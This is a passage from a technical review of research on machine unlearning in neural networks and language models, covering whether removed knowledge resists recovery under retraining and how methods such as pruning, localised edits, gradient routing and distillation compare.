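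The table shows their results for a one-billion-parameter Llama model that unlearned information about invented authors. Higher extraction strength again means less forgetting, and utility measures performance on material the model should keep.

| Model | Weight distance | Extraction strength: unlearned | Extraction strength: retrained on forget and retain data | Utility before this retraining |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
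| Never trained on the forget set | – | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.596 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.9 | 0.086 | 0.401 | 0.199 |
| RMU | 0.8 | 0.105 | 0.742 | 0.561 |
| Earlier pruning method | 120.6 | 0.124 | 0.237 | 0.486 |
| Chen and colleagues' pruning | 81.4 | 0.099 | 0.201 | 0.494 |

The control barely changed, so the retraining itself added very little knowledge. RMU and the new pruning method started from similar levels, but RMU recovered far more. The new method also recovered slightly less than the earlier pruning method, although it had moved the weights a shorter distance. The new method's main drawback was lost utility. In a larger model, a stronger version kept accuracy on cybersecurity questions at about 42% after training on retained data, but lowered a general knowledge score from 78.8% to 66.8%.

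An edit can survive retraining because the gradient for a weight in a linear layer is proportional to the activity of its input. If that input is inactive on the retraining data, training cannot change the weight, so an edit to it remains. The linear model of Fazel and colleagues has the same property. The protection weakens if the attacker also has some of the forgotten data, which makes those inputs active again. With the new pruning method, extraction strength rose to 0.133 after training on retained data alone and to 0.201 after training on both retained and forgotten data.

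Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the new predictor is much better at separating pruning from methods that change nearly every weight than at ranking those methods against each other. Some of its high correlation may therefore reflect the difference between these two families of methods.

### Forgetting that cannot be reversed

Some unlearned models fail to recover when retrained. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, applied 100 unlearning requests in a row to a six-billion-parameter model. With gradient ascent at a low learning rate, accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 16.8%, and brief retraining on that set raised it to 80.8%. At ten times the learning rate, accuracy fell to zero, and retraining raised it to only 2.1%.

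The model's accuracy on retained text also fell, from 65.5% at the start to 1.8% after the failed recovery. Xu and colleagues use the term "irreversible forgetting" only for a permanent loss confined to the forget set, so it does not apply to this collapse.

After reversible forgetting, the main direction in which each layer's activity varied was nearly the same as before unlearning, but after irreversible collapse it had rotated in many layers and did not return. The choice of retraining data made little difference. Even retraining on unrelated text realigned the internal activity after reversible forgetting, which suggests that the original structure had survived.

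Xu and colleagues explain the contrast with an expansion of the network's output. If unlearning changes the weights of two successive linear layers from W₁ and W₂ to W₁ + E₁ and W₂ + E₂, their product changes by

E₂W₁ + W₂E₁ + E₂E₁

Suppose both weights are single numbers equal to 1. If each changes by 0.01, the first two terms total 0.02 and the last is only 0.0001. If each changes by 0.5, the first two total 1 and the last is 0.25. The effect of small updates confined to a few layers is therefore close to linear, while large updates across many layers interact.

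A shift in internal activity does not by itself make forgetting last. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) measured internal change in 11 unlearned versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Models whose activity had changed more on the forgotten material recovered more of it, with a rank correlation of 0.65. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, since a method that removes nothing leaves nothing to recover. But RMU changed activity a lot on the forgotten material and only a little on general material, and the model still regained 27 percentage points of accuracy. Models whose activity had changed greatly on general material recovered little because they had already collapsed.

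### Starting from new weights

Distillation can discard a model's old weights while keeping some of its abilities. In the experiments with English and Korean, Lee and colleagues first trained a fresh network to imitate a model that had never learned Korean. No such model is available in practice, so they also trained a fresh network to imitate a bilingual model that had unlearned Korean by ordinary methods. This network relearned Korean much more slowly than the model it imitated, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained without any Korean.

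The quality of the first unlearning step still mattered. In arithmetic, RMU left the teacher with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division. After a method that made the model maximally uncertain about forgotten answers, the teacher scored 80% and 1.3%, respectively. Distillation improved robustness in both cases, but less after RMU.

Training a fresh network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model only partly before distillation. They replaced its weights θ with

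(1 − α)θ + αβN

where N is random noise, α sets how much of the old weights to discard, and β sets the scale of the noise. With α = 0 the model is unchanged, and with α = β = 1 it is a new random network. Larger values of α made relearning slower but required more training to restore the wanted skills. At its strongest, the method matched the robustness of a model trained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the compute.

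The unlearned behaviour's survival depended on how much of the old network remained, as in the experiments on weight distance. But here distillation rebuilds the wanted behaviour after the damage, so the weights can move far without leaving the model useless. The rebuilt network can form useful features, but it has no training examples that would lead it to form features specific to Korean.

### More careful edits

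Other recent methods try to leave most of the network as it was. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, choose each step to reduce forgotten outputs as much as possible for a given change in retained ones. If g is the gradient that increases the forget loss and G measures how strongly each direction in weight space affects retained outputs, the step is proportional to

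G⁻¹g

Suppose g has equal components in two directions, and G is 100 in the first and 1 in the second. The step is a hundred times smaller in the first direction, where a step of the same size would do more harm. This calculation is related to the closed-form step of Golatkar and colleagues.

This approach improved the trade-off between forgetting and retained performance on two benchmarks, but later fine-tuning still weakened the forgetting. McKinney and colleagues partly remedied this by saving the update and adding it again after fine-tuning. The saved update often worked on the changed model, and more reliably than updates from other methods. A developer who controls the model can use this to maintain unlearning with little compute, but it offers no protection once an attacker has the weights.

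In *Where, What, and How to Forget* (November 2026), Das and Roy tested a method that edits only components with a measured causal role in a hazardous skill, while avoiding changes in directions important for general skills. For a fair comparison, they started the recovery tests with the models from all methods at about 40% accuracy on hazardous questions. Models edited with their method generally recovered the skill more slowly than the others, but their accuracy still rose substantially with further training, which Das and Roy describe as "delayed rather than prevented recovery". Steering the model's internal activity also brought back some of the skill.

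In *BLADE*, Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) restrict unlearning to small added matrices that contain about 0.2% as many weights as the model. Their method stops unlearning a word once the model is uncertain enough about it. It performed well on several benchmarks and against rephrased questions, but it was vulnerable to retraining on the forget set. They suspect that the method changes the model only just enough to hide the forgotten text.

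### The update or the original training

Most of these predictors describe the unlearning update. Weight distance, the choice of weights, the shift in internal activity and the order of unlearning could all vary while the original training stayed the same. Distillation also depends on how much of the old network a developer discards, whatever training regime produced that network.

Data similarity is more closely connected to the original training regime, because rich training can change which examples have aligned gradients. A richly trained network might therefore recover a forgotten answer from sentences that would have no effect on a lazily trained one. Yoon and colleagues did not vary the regime, so their results cannot show whether this happens.

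Unlearning may itself be a small, nearly lazy change to a network with rich features. The network would keep the features from its original training, and unlearning would mainly change how it uses them. This would explain why methods that barely move the weights are fragile, why unrelated text can restore a model, and why a fresh network relearns slowly. It also fits the linear theory that Xiao and colleagues used to predict which parts of an unlearning update return first. Saved Gauss-Newton updates are further evidence for near-linearity, because an update calculated at one set of weights often remained useful at another.

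The evidence for this interpretation is indirect. A short distance in weight space does not guarantee lazy training, and these studies did not track the tangent kernel through unlearning. RMU is difficult to explain this way because it substantially changes internal activity on the forgotten material, yet models readily recover that material. Cheng and Amiri also found nonlinear changes along the paths between original and unlearned models. Near-linearity alone does not make an edit fragile, because a linear edit can survive if the retraining data do not affect the weights it changed.

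The claim that unlearning is nearly lazy is easy to test. Researchers could linearise a network at its weights just before unlearning, apply the unlearning update to the linear version, and compare its outputs with those of the unlearned network. They could also measure the kernel before and after unlearning. If the outputs disagreed and the kernel changed greatly, but the network still recovered quickly, the claim would be wrong for that method.

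Testing whether recovery depends on rich features would require a different experiment. Researchers would train lazy and rich networks to the same accuracy, use the same method to suppress the same facts to the same level, and retrain on independent facts. If the lazy networks recovered as much as the rich ones, relative to lazy controls that had never learned the material, rich features would not explain the recovery. The classifier with fixed features already shows that relearning one group can restore another without feature learning. For this kind of recovery, overlap between the groups may therefore matter more than the regime in which the network first learned them.

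## Whether knowing or choosing the location makes removal last

Most unlearning methods change weights across a network without identifying which ones hold the unwanted behaviour. If the hypothesis is right, changing only those weights should cause less damage and leave less for retraining to restore. Researchers can look for the weights in a trained network, or decide during training where the network will store the behaviour.

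### Finding a fact and editing it

Causal tracing is a common way to look for a fact in a language model. The researcher gives the model a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and records its internal activity. The researcher then runs the prompt again, adding noise to the representation of the subject so that the model no longer gives the right answer. This noisy run is repeated many times, each time restoring the recorded activity at one layer and one word. If restoring a layer's activity brings the answer back, that layer carries information the answer depends on. The editing method ROME uses causal tracing to choose a layer, then makes a small change to that layer's weights to replace the fact.

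In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found that editing a fact does not reliably work best in the layers where tracing locates it. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) cites this result and a similar one for unlearning as evidence that success does not depend on targeting the weights that localisation methods select.

One possible explanation is that a fact retrieved at one layer still has to pass through all the later ones. If layer 6 retrieves "Paris", an edit at layer 10 can add a stronger signal for "Rome", which changes the answer even though layer 6 still retrieves "Paris". An edit can therefore change the output without changing the part of the model that stores the fact, so a changed output is not evidence that the edit will last.

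### Facts planted in known weights

Nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact, so when a removal method fails, it is hard to tell whether it targeted the wrong weights or whether changing the right ones would not have helped either. Boglioni and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the location themselves. They took the profiles of 1,200 fictional people from an existing dataset, divided the people into six groups, and continued training two language models, one with one billion weights and the other with seven billion. Text about each group could update only that group's own 5% of the eligible weights, scattered at random through the network, while ordinary text could update every weight. Three groups supplied the forget set and the other three supplied the retain set.

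Precision here is the probability that a weight assigned to the forget groups shows stronger signs of editing than a weight outside them. A method that ignores location scores 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, the most precise of three existing methods was SimNPO, which trains a model to make the forgotten answers less likely. It scored only 0.515. Judged by outputs, SimNPO forgot almost as well as an "oracle" method that was given the weights to change and had a precision of 0.915.

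The researchers then fine-tuned each model on questions about other people it had memorised, and asked it 200 times about each of 100 people in the forget set. The oracle's models revealed the fewest email addresses, but they were no more resistant than SimNPO's on phone numbers and driving licences. With one imprecise method, the larger model revealed no phone numbers.

The comparison also does not isolate the effect of location, because the oracle and SimNPO minimise different losses. A better control would run the oracle's loss without restricting it to the planted weights. Still, the planted weights made up 15% of those eligible and followed no pattern, so any advantage came from knowing where the facts were rather than from the facts being stored compactly.

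### Inferring the location from the forget set

Without planted facts, a method has to infer the location. Localised unlearning does this by selecting a small set of weights tied to the forget examples and updating only those. *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization* (Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues, 2024) compared several selection rules in image classifiers. Some earlier studies had placed memorised examples in the layers nearest the output, while another had found them in a few channels (groups of weights that together detect one feature) scattered across the network, with different channels for each example.

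Rules that chose whole layers without using the forget set either damaged the network or failed to make it forget well. An existing algorithm instead selects individual channels scattered across the network. It resets the channel with the largest product of weights and gradients on a forget example, and repeats this until the network misclassifies the example. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues developed a less compute-intensive method from this idea, which resets the selected weights and then fine-tunes them. Across three datasets, it came closer to a retrained network than earlier methods did, including those that update every weight. They measured unlearning by comparing outputs, so the results support the idea that choosing the location helps suppress a behaviour cleanly, but don't show whether it slows relearning.

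*Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026) tested four ways of locating knowledge in language models before deleting it and found no clear advantage over untargeted edits. One method split the weights of some layers into components and deleted those tied to facts about film directors. Accuracy on those facts fell from 90% to between 66% and 70% before the edit began to damage neighbouring facts. An untargeted method lowered accuracy by about 70 percentage points, although Proud and Fram did not check the side effects of a reduction that large.

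Another method is to edit features associated with Harry Potter or the Republic of Ireland. Models edited this way resisted retraining better than models unlearned with representation misdirection (RMU). But when Proud and Fram applied the same kind of edit to randomly chosen features, several of those models also resisted retraining, even though the edits had removed less. The resistance may have come from the kind of edit rather than its location. The random controls were incomplete, so the question remains open.

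They also compared edits to one layer with edits to more layers, using RMU to remove an eight-billion-parameter model's ability to write working Perl programs. When they edited only layer 6, all five runs met the target of removing at least half the original performance without exceeding the limits on damage to other skills. When they edited between three and all 36 layers, at most two runs in five did so. In one run that edited every layer, the share of problems solved fell from 45.5% to 11.4% within six training steps, which left almost no chance to stop in time.

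However, all five of the clean single-layer models regained at least half of their lost performance after training on eight examples. Eight examples are far too few to teach a programming language, so much of the skill must have survived. It is unclear whether a wider edit would have lasted longer, because Proud and Fram chose layer 6 after seeing earlier results and the wider edits rarely produced a clean model to compare. The result still shows that confining an edit can reduce collateral damage without making the removal durable.

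### Cutting a network down to one skill

Some skills depend on identifiable parts of a network. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that disabling particular attention heads, the units that pass information between words, removes particular skills. But such parts may also serve other skills, as some neurons did in the modular arithmetic networks.

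In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tried to prune a general network until only one skill was left. Their networks received a string of ones and zeros, some of which specified which other positions to examine, and had to determine whether those positions held an odd or even number of ones. Each network learned two compound skills, both built from three simpler ones. The researchers then removed the neurons that mattered least for the skill they wanted to keep and briefly trained the remaining network.

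When they pruned as much as they could without losing the ability to restore the wanted skill, they could often restore some of the unwanted one too. The 1,000 steps of retraining were too few to learn a compound skill from nothing, so parts of the unwanted skill must have survived. The overlap between the two skills varied greatly across random starting points, and in some networks pruning did remove the unwanted skill for good.

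Michaud and colleagues reduced the overlap with a penalty called the group lasso, which adds up the size of each neuron's weights:

R(θ) = Σ_g √(Σ_{i in g} θᵢ²)

Here g is the group of weights belonging to one neuron. Two weights of 1 add 2 to the penalty if they belong to different neurons, but only √2 (about 1.41) if they belong to the same one. Training with this penalty therefore concentrates weights in fewer neurons. After 10,000 steps of such training on the wanted skill alone, the researchers could prune more neurons, and they could not restore the unwanted skill at any level of pruning. The penalty also shrinks any weights that the wanted skill does not need, so it may have erased the unwanted skill as well as separating the two.

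Michaud and colleagues pruned a language model with one billion weights to specialise it in Python code, removing either the neurons that seemed least relevant or neurons chosen at random. After moderate retraining on Python, both versions performed equally well. The researchers did not measure what happened to the model's other skills, so targeted pruning might still have been better at removing those.

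### Why memorised text is hard to separate

Ordinary training may mix a behaviour with others so much that no method could later remove it without damaging the others. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, examined this possibility with small language models trained on 20,000 children's stories. They added 100 stories, each repeated 128 times so that the model would memorise them. In a second version, they attached random strings of tokens to the repeated stories.

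The researchers used two existing methods to find the neurons responsible for the repeated text, then deleted those neurons. Removing ordinary stories harmed the model's performance on new stories more than removing random strings did. One method worked very well on random strings but poorly on the stories.

They then proved, for a two-layer linear network, that training can favour the entangled solution. Each text has general features, which it shares with other texts, and features of its own. A network could memorise a text using only the text's own features, and deleting the memory would then affect nothing else. But under the theorem's assumptions about the starting weights, gradient descent with very small steps finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, and spreading the memory over many features makes that sum smaller.

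Suppose a text activates three general features and one of its own, each with strength 1, and memorising it requires the output to rise by 2. If the weights start near zero, changing only the weight on the text's own feature by 2 adds about 4 to the sum of squared weights. Changing all four weights by 0.5 gives the same output and adds only about 1, but it stores most of the memory in weights on features that the model also needs for other texts.

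The theorem assumes that the entangled solution still fits every other training example. If those examples already fix the network's output for every combination of general features, a linear network has to use the text's own features instead. The proof therefore shows only that training can favour the entangled solution when both solutions are available.

### Memorization Sinks

As a remedy, Ghosal and colleagues reserved some neurons for repeated text, which updated only those neurons, while all other text updated the rest. They found that the model performed worse on new stories even before they deleted the reserved neurons, because its general neurons had learned nothing from the repeated stories. Deleting the reserved neurons made performance worse still.

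The reserved neurons stayed active while the others trained, so the others adjusted to their output. If the reserved neurons add 0.2 to an output, the rest of the network learns to supply the target minus 0.2, and deleting the reserved neurons leaves the output 0.2 too low. Ghosal and colleagues call this co-adaptation, and prove that it occurs in a simple linear network even when the memorised example never updates the general neurons. Storing a behaviour in a known place is therefore not enough to ensure that deleting it leaves the network's other behaviour intact.

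Their own method, Memorization Sinks, controls which neurons are active:

1. In each feed-forward layer, 70% of the neurons are shared by all text. The other 30% form a pool of "sinks".
2. Each text has an identifier that switches on a fixed 30% of the pool and switches off the rest. A repeated text therefore activates the same sinks every time.
3. The shared neurons and the active sinks train together on that text.
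4. After training, the researchers delete the whole pool.

Between repetitions of a memorised text, training on other texts tends to overwrite its details in the shared neurons. The text's sinks are inactive for most of that training, so they keep the details. Once the sinks help to reproduce the text, the remaining error is small, so it pushes the shared neurons only weakly towards memorising the text. The shared neurons also train with constantly changing sinks, which stops them from depending on any particular sinks.

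After deletion, the model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model. Its loss on the repeated stories rose from near zero to about 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorised them. In language models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, deleting the sinks closed at least half the gap between the loss on repeated text and on new text. The method still worked when 10% of the repetitions had the wrong identifier, but it isolated the memorised text much less well when 50% did.

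After deletion, the loss on repeated stories was still lower than that of a model that had never memorised them, so the shared neurons probably kept some of the text. A relearning test could show how much this matters, but Ghosal and colleagues report only these losses and leave deliberate extraction attempts to future work.

### Confining a whole subject to removable parts

Other researchers have confined whole subjects to chosen parts of a model and then tested relearning. Their methods build on *Gradient Routing* (2024), which blocks or reweights gradients during training so that chosen data update only chosen parts of a network. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) applied an improved version to a 254-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia, to make its knowledge of biology removable.

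The researchers reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each block. Articles labelled as biology updated only these parts. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved parts off, so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. The remaining articles trained the whole model normally. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

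The researchers then fine-tuned the model on equal amounts of biology and other text, and counted the steps until its loss on biology matched that of a model trained normally on everything. This took 350 steps, compared with 50 for a model that had unlearned biology through RMU. Models trained without biology articles, which are the control that a relearning test needs, took 325 steps, or 350 if the researchers had also filtered out medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Compared with these controls, the model with the deleted parts showed almost no savings in relearning.

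Some of the delay came from the method slightly weakening the model. It reduced performance on general text about as much as a 5% cut in training compute would, and a less capable model may relearn more slowly. To check this, Shilov and colleagues also fine-tuned models trained without biology articles, whose training they had stopped early at the same general loss. In the later stages of fine-tuning, their model performed much like these, which suggests that it resisted relearning no more than a model that had never learned the subject.

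In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) used a method called GRAM, which adds a small removable module for each subject alongside the main feed-forward layers. Text on a subject always updates that subject's module and sometimes updates the shared weights. During training on general text, the researchers sometimes activated a random module, which made the shared weights less sensitive to whether a module is present.

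The researchers express performance as the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would give the same loss, so 1 means the model performs as well as an ordinary one. The table gives results for models trained on children's stories, where they removed some topics and kept others. "Adapters" are small sets of weights trained on one topic after the main model is frozen, and MaxEnt is a method that unlearns a topic after training.

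| Method | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after brief fine-tuning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Filtered training data | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Adapters | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Models still score well on removed topics because children's stories have so much in common. GRAM recovered about as much as the filtered models did, while MaxEnt recovered almost completely. The adapters' low scores come partly from a weaker main model, which scored 0.84 on general stories, compared with 0.94 for GRAM.

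Roland and colleagues found a similar pattern in an 800-million-weight model trained on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM's results also stayed close to those of filtering in models of up to five billion weights. But the fine-tuning test used only 512 sequences per subject at every model size, so it became weaker relative to the original training as the models grew.

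GRAM did better than filtering when half of the training data had no labels. Filtering left unlabelled text on the unwanted subjects in the training data, and the filtered models scored 0.85 on those subjects, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. GRAM may have done better because unlabelled text on an unwanted subject collects in that subject's module, as a measurement by Shilov and colleagues suggests. They trained another model on English and Spanish stories, confining Spanish to reserved weights. When they then let every text update any weight, Spanish text still produced much larger relative updates in the reserved weights than English text did.

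These experiments support the later steps in the hypothesis. When training confines a subject to known parts of a model and the rest learns to work without them, deleting those parts can be about as lasting as never having taught the subject. But the researchers chose the location themselves, using masks and modules, and did not compare lazy with rich training, so their results don't show that rich training would produce this separation by itself.

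### Edited facts under later training

A confined behaviour may also be easy to lose by accident. In *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Wen and Zhang (2025) edited 50 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer language model, and then fine-tuned the model on unrelated material. One edit, for example, taught the model that Apple had developed Windows Mobile. They continued each edit until it succeeded. They also tracked 100 other facts that the model had known confidently since pretraining.

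One editing method fine-tuned only layer 1, and ROME changed only layer 6. The later training used web text, factual statements, film reviews or instructions with answers. The model lost edited facts more readily than facts from pretraining. Editing lowered recall of the pretraining facts from 100% to about 80%, but the later training left it almost unchanged.

How well edits lasted also depended on the kind of later training. ROME edits survived worst when the model trained on web text, film reviews or instructions, but best when it trained on factual statements in the same format as the edits. MALMEN edits, whose weight changes are calculated by a second network, lasted about as well as pretraining facts except after training on the factual statements.

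Wen and Zhang varied which layers they trained after an edit. Edits to layer 1 lasted better when they froze more of the early layers. Training only the layers after the 40th preserved edited facts as well as facts from pretraining. In another test, they edited layer 10 and then trained a window of five layers. Training damaged the edits most when the window was centred on layer 10, but the window's position hardly affected facts from pretraining.

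The window test is stronger evidence about location than the comparison between edited and pretraining facts, because it changes only where later training takes place. An edited fact is false and recent, and it contradicts an answer the model gave confidently. Any of these could make it fragile. The window test's result matches Chen and colleagues' finding that unlearning edits last when retraining does not update the weights those edits changed.

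Spreading an edit over several layers does not necessarily protect it. MEMIT, a method related to ROME that does this, retained fewer facts than ROME. But Wen and Zhang used MEMIT to edit ten facts at once, so the larger total change to the model could also explain the difference.

A confined behaviour can thus be easy both to cut out and to overwrite. This helps a developer who wants to remove the behaviour, but is a problem for one who wants an added correction to last. Unlearning often involves both aims, because the update that suppresses a behaviour is itself an edit that needs to last. The single-layer Perl edits caused little damage elsewhere, but eight examples undid much of their effect because the skill they suppressed was still in the model. A developer can protect such an edit by freezing its layer during later training, but an attacker with access to the weights can train any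 layer.

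## Facts and safety behaviour learned in pretraining or in fine-tuning

A language model learns most of its facts in pretraining, and developers usually add its safety behaviour afterwards by fine-tuning. Even if pretraining is rich and fine-tuning is lazy, a difference in how easily facts and safety behaviour can be removed could have other causes, because pretraining also uses far more text, repeats many facts in different wordings and mixes them with everything else the model is learning. It is also unclear how often fine-tuning is lazy.

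### When fine-tuning is lazy

*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) tested this on RoBERTa-base, a model trained to fill in missing words. The tests covered 14 classification tasks, with 16 or 64 training examples per class. Each task was phrased as a gap to fill. To judge a film review, for example, the model chose between "great" and "terrible" to complete a sentence about the film.

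They first built a classifier from the pretrained model's tangent kernel alone, which is what lazy fine-tuning would be equivalent to. They counted a task as solved if this classifier reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance. They then checked whether fine-tuning itself was lazy, which required the linearised model to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning and the kernel to stay roughly the same. The kernel classifier solved 12 of the 14 tasks, and eight of those also passed the other two checks. The table gives accuracy (%) on some of the tasks with 64 examples per class and plain gradient descent.

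| Task | Fine-tuned model | Kernel alone |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| Subjective or objective sentence (Subj) | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2 | 77.8 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 77.3 | 65.5 |

The researchers set generous thresholds by hand. They accepted an average relative change of up to 2 in the kernel's entries, so a kernel whose entries had all doubled would still have counted as fixed.

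Malladi and colleagues explain the pattern by how closely a task resembles pretraining. If the pretrained model can already almost solve the task, its errors are small and its weights hardly need to change. They proved a version of this for very wide networks. The prompt matters because it affects how much the task looks like pretraining. The TREC prompt was only a colon, which gave little indication of the task. When they replaced the blank in the prompt with a newly added classifier, the kernel trailed fine-tuning by up to 16 percentage points on tasks where it had previously trailed by only three.

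Under this explanation, different kinds of fine-tuning could fall into different regimes. A pretrained model can already write a refusal, so learning when to refuse might need only a small change. It cannot predict the birth year of an invented person, so learning such facts starts from large errors and is less likely to fall in the lazy regime. Malladi and colleagues tested neither case, since their experiments covered only classification with few examples.

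Newer measurements also show that fine-tuning is not automatically lazy. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. They added a penalty, (λ/2)|θ − θ0|², for moving away from the pretrained weights, and compared each model's predictions with those of its linearised counterpart. The table gives their results on film reviews; a smaller divergence means the two sets of predictions were more alike.

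| Penalty λ | Distance from pretrained weights | Divergence from linearised model | Accuracy (%) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2.52 | 0.540 | 91.6 |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 0.578 | 92.4 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.545 | 92.8 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.433 | 91.2 |
| 50 | 0.29 | 0.320 | 89.3 |

A strong penalty made fine-tuning more nearly linear, though it lowered accuracy somewhat at λ = 50. But raising λ from 0 to 1 cut the distance in weight space by four-fifths and left the divergence almost unchanged. A short distance is therefore poor evidence of lazy training, even when the model and the task stay the same.

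For larger models, *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) reports lazy behaviour in LLaMA-3-8B, in support of a theory about the model's output head, but Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP was not lazy. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the models, tasks and amounts of training data all differed. They do mean that the regime has to be measured, since it can't be inferred from the fact that a model was fine-tuned.

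### Real and invented faces and landmarks

Chew, Lu and colleagues directly compared knowledge learned in pretraining with knowledge learned in fine-tuning in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (October 2026). They used two models that answer questions about images, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. The pretrained knowledge concerned real people and landmarks. The fine-tuned knowledge concerned 40 fictitious people and 40 fictitious landmarks, which they taught the models using LoRA. They then applied the same unlearning method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), with the same settings to both kinds of knowledge. NPO resembles gradient ascent but pushes less hard on an example as the model forgets it.

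Performance on the fictitious people and landmarks dropped sharply within the first pass through the forget set. Knowledge of the real ones declined much more slowly in both models. The difference was smaller when the researchers averaged results across eight unlearning methods, some of which barely worked or made the models collapse.

They also offer a theoretical reason why pretrained knowledge should be harder to remove. Fine-tuned knowledge has an easy solution, which is to restore the pretrained weights. To forget something learned in pretraining, the model has to move to new weights. Suppose its score on the unwanted knowledge must fall by γ, and moving the weights by one unit changes that score by at most K. The weights then have to move at least γ/K. If every move of length d costs at least μd²/2 − ε₀d in retained performance, and the required move is long enough for this cost to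 be positive, the total cost is at least

μγ²/(2K²) − ε₀γ/K

With γ = 1, K = 2, μ = 4 and ε₀ = 0.5, the weights must move at least 0.5 units, and retained performance falls by at least 0.25.

The argument is weaker than it looks because it assumes that moving the weights in any direction eventually harms what the model should keep. This is close to assuming that pretrained knowledge is entangled with everything else, and Chew and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong. In the earlier example with four weights, subtracting the task vector removed one behaviour without affecting the other, which the assumption would rule out. Restoring the pretrained weights also erases every fine-tuned fact, including any the developer wants to keep. The argument applies equally to lazy and rich fine-tuning, so it is no reason to attribute the difference to the regime.

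Chew and colleagues tuned each of nine unlearning methods separately, and none removed pretrained knowledge cleanly. Gradient ascent combined with training on retained material gave the best overall balance, but in LLaVA it lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about retained images from 72% to 48%. In Qwen, representation misdirection (RMU) stopped the model from connecting pictures with names but did not remove the knowledge. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about forgotten images fell from 89% to 2%, while accuracy on text questions about the same people and things fell only from 86% to 84%.

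These experiments measured suppression and collateral damage. For relearning, the most useful comparison is still Deeb and Roger's. After retraining, their models recovered most of their pretrained facts but, with two of the three unlearning methods, far fewer of their fine-tuned facts. Pretrained knowledge was slower to suppress and more likely to return, although the evidence for these two findings comes from different models and tests.

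### Editing methods as unlearning methods

The best way to remove a fact may also depend on whether the model learned it in pretraining or fine-tuning. Knowledge editing normally replaces one answer with another, but the new answer can be a refusal or "I don't know". In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared editing methods used this way with standard unlearning methods. For pretrained knowledge, they tried to remove the answers to 40 of 217 questions about the real world. For fine-tuned knowledge, they taught the models 400 answers about invented contracts and tried to remove 20.

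The table shows how much of the correct answer's wording Llama2-7B reproduced, on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores should be low for answers the model was meant to forget and high for those it was meant to retain. The first three methods use standard unlearning and the last two use editing. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent with training on the retain set, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the original answer.

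| Method | Pretrained: forgotten | Pretrained: retained | Fine-tuned: forgotten | Fine-tuned: retained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| DPO | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

AlphaEdit, which restricts weight changes to directions that should leave other knowledge unchanged, separated forgotten from retained answers best for pretrained facts, but it suppressed nearly everything on fine-tuned facts. DPO separated them better for fine-tuned facts, with a gap of 0.68 between retained and forgotten answers, compared with 0.09 for pretrained facts. Gradient ascent destroyed the model's answers to all the real-world questions but was fairly selective on the contracts.

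The pattern did not hold in Mistral-7B. Gradient difference scored 0.00 on the real-world answers to be forgotten and 0.52 on those to be retained, a wider gap than AlphaEdit's 0.26 and 0.66. On the contracts, standard unlearning again did better than editing.

The two datasets differ in more than when the model learned them. The contract questions are synthetic and closely related, whereas the real-world questions cover varied subjects. An edit to one contract answer may therefore spread to similar questions that the model should still answer. A fairer test would teach a model varied facts by fine-tuning, or teach it the contracts in pretraining.

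An editing method may get good results without erasing the original fact. WISE, for example, keeps its edits in a separate set of weights, so the old answer could survive in the main ones.

### Paraphrases and shared passages

Unlearning can become easier or harder even if the stage of learning stays the same. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, taught models the same invented facts by fine-tuning and varied only how the training text expressed them. One dataset had 862 facts about 100 people, and the other had 20 questions and answers about each of 200 authors. They fine-tuned all the weights of three language models, which had between two and seven billion weights each, and then unlearned some of the facts by gradient ascent or by subtracting a task vector.

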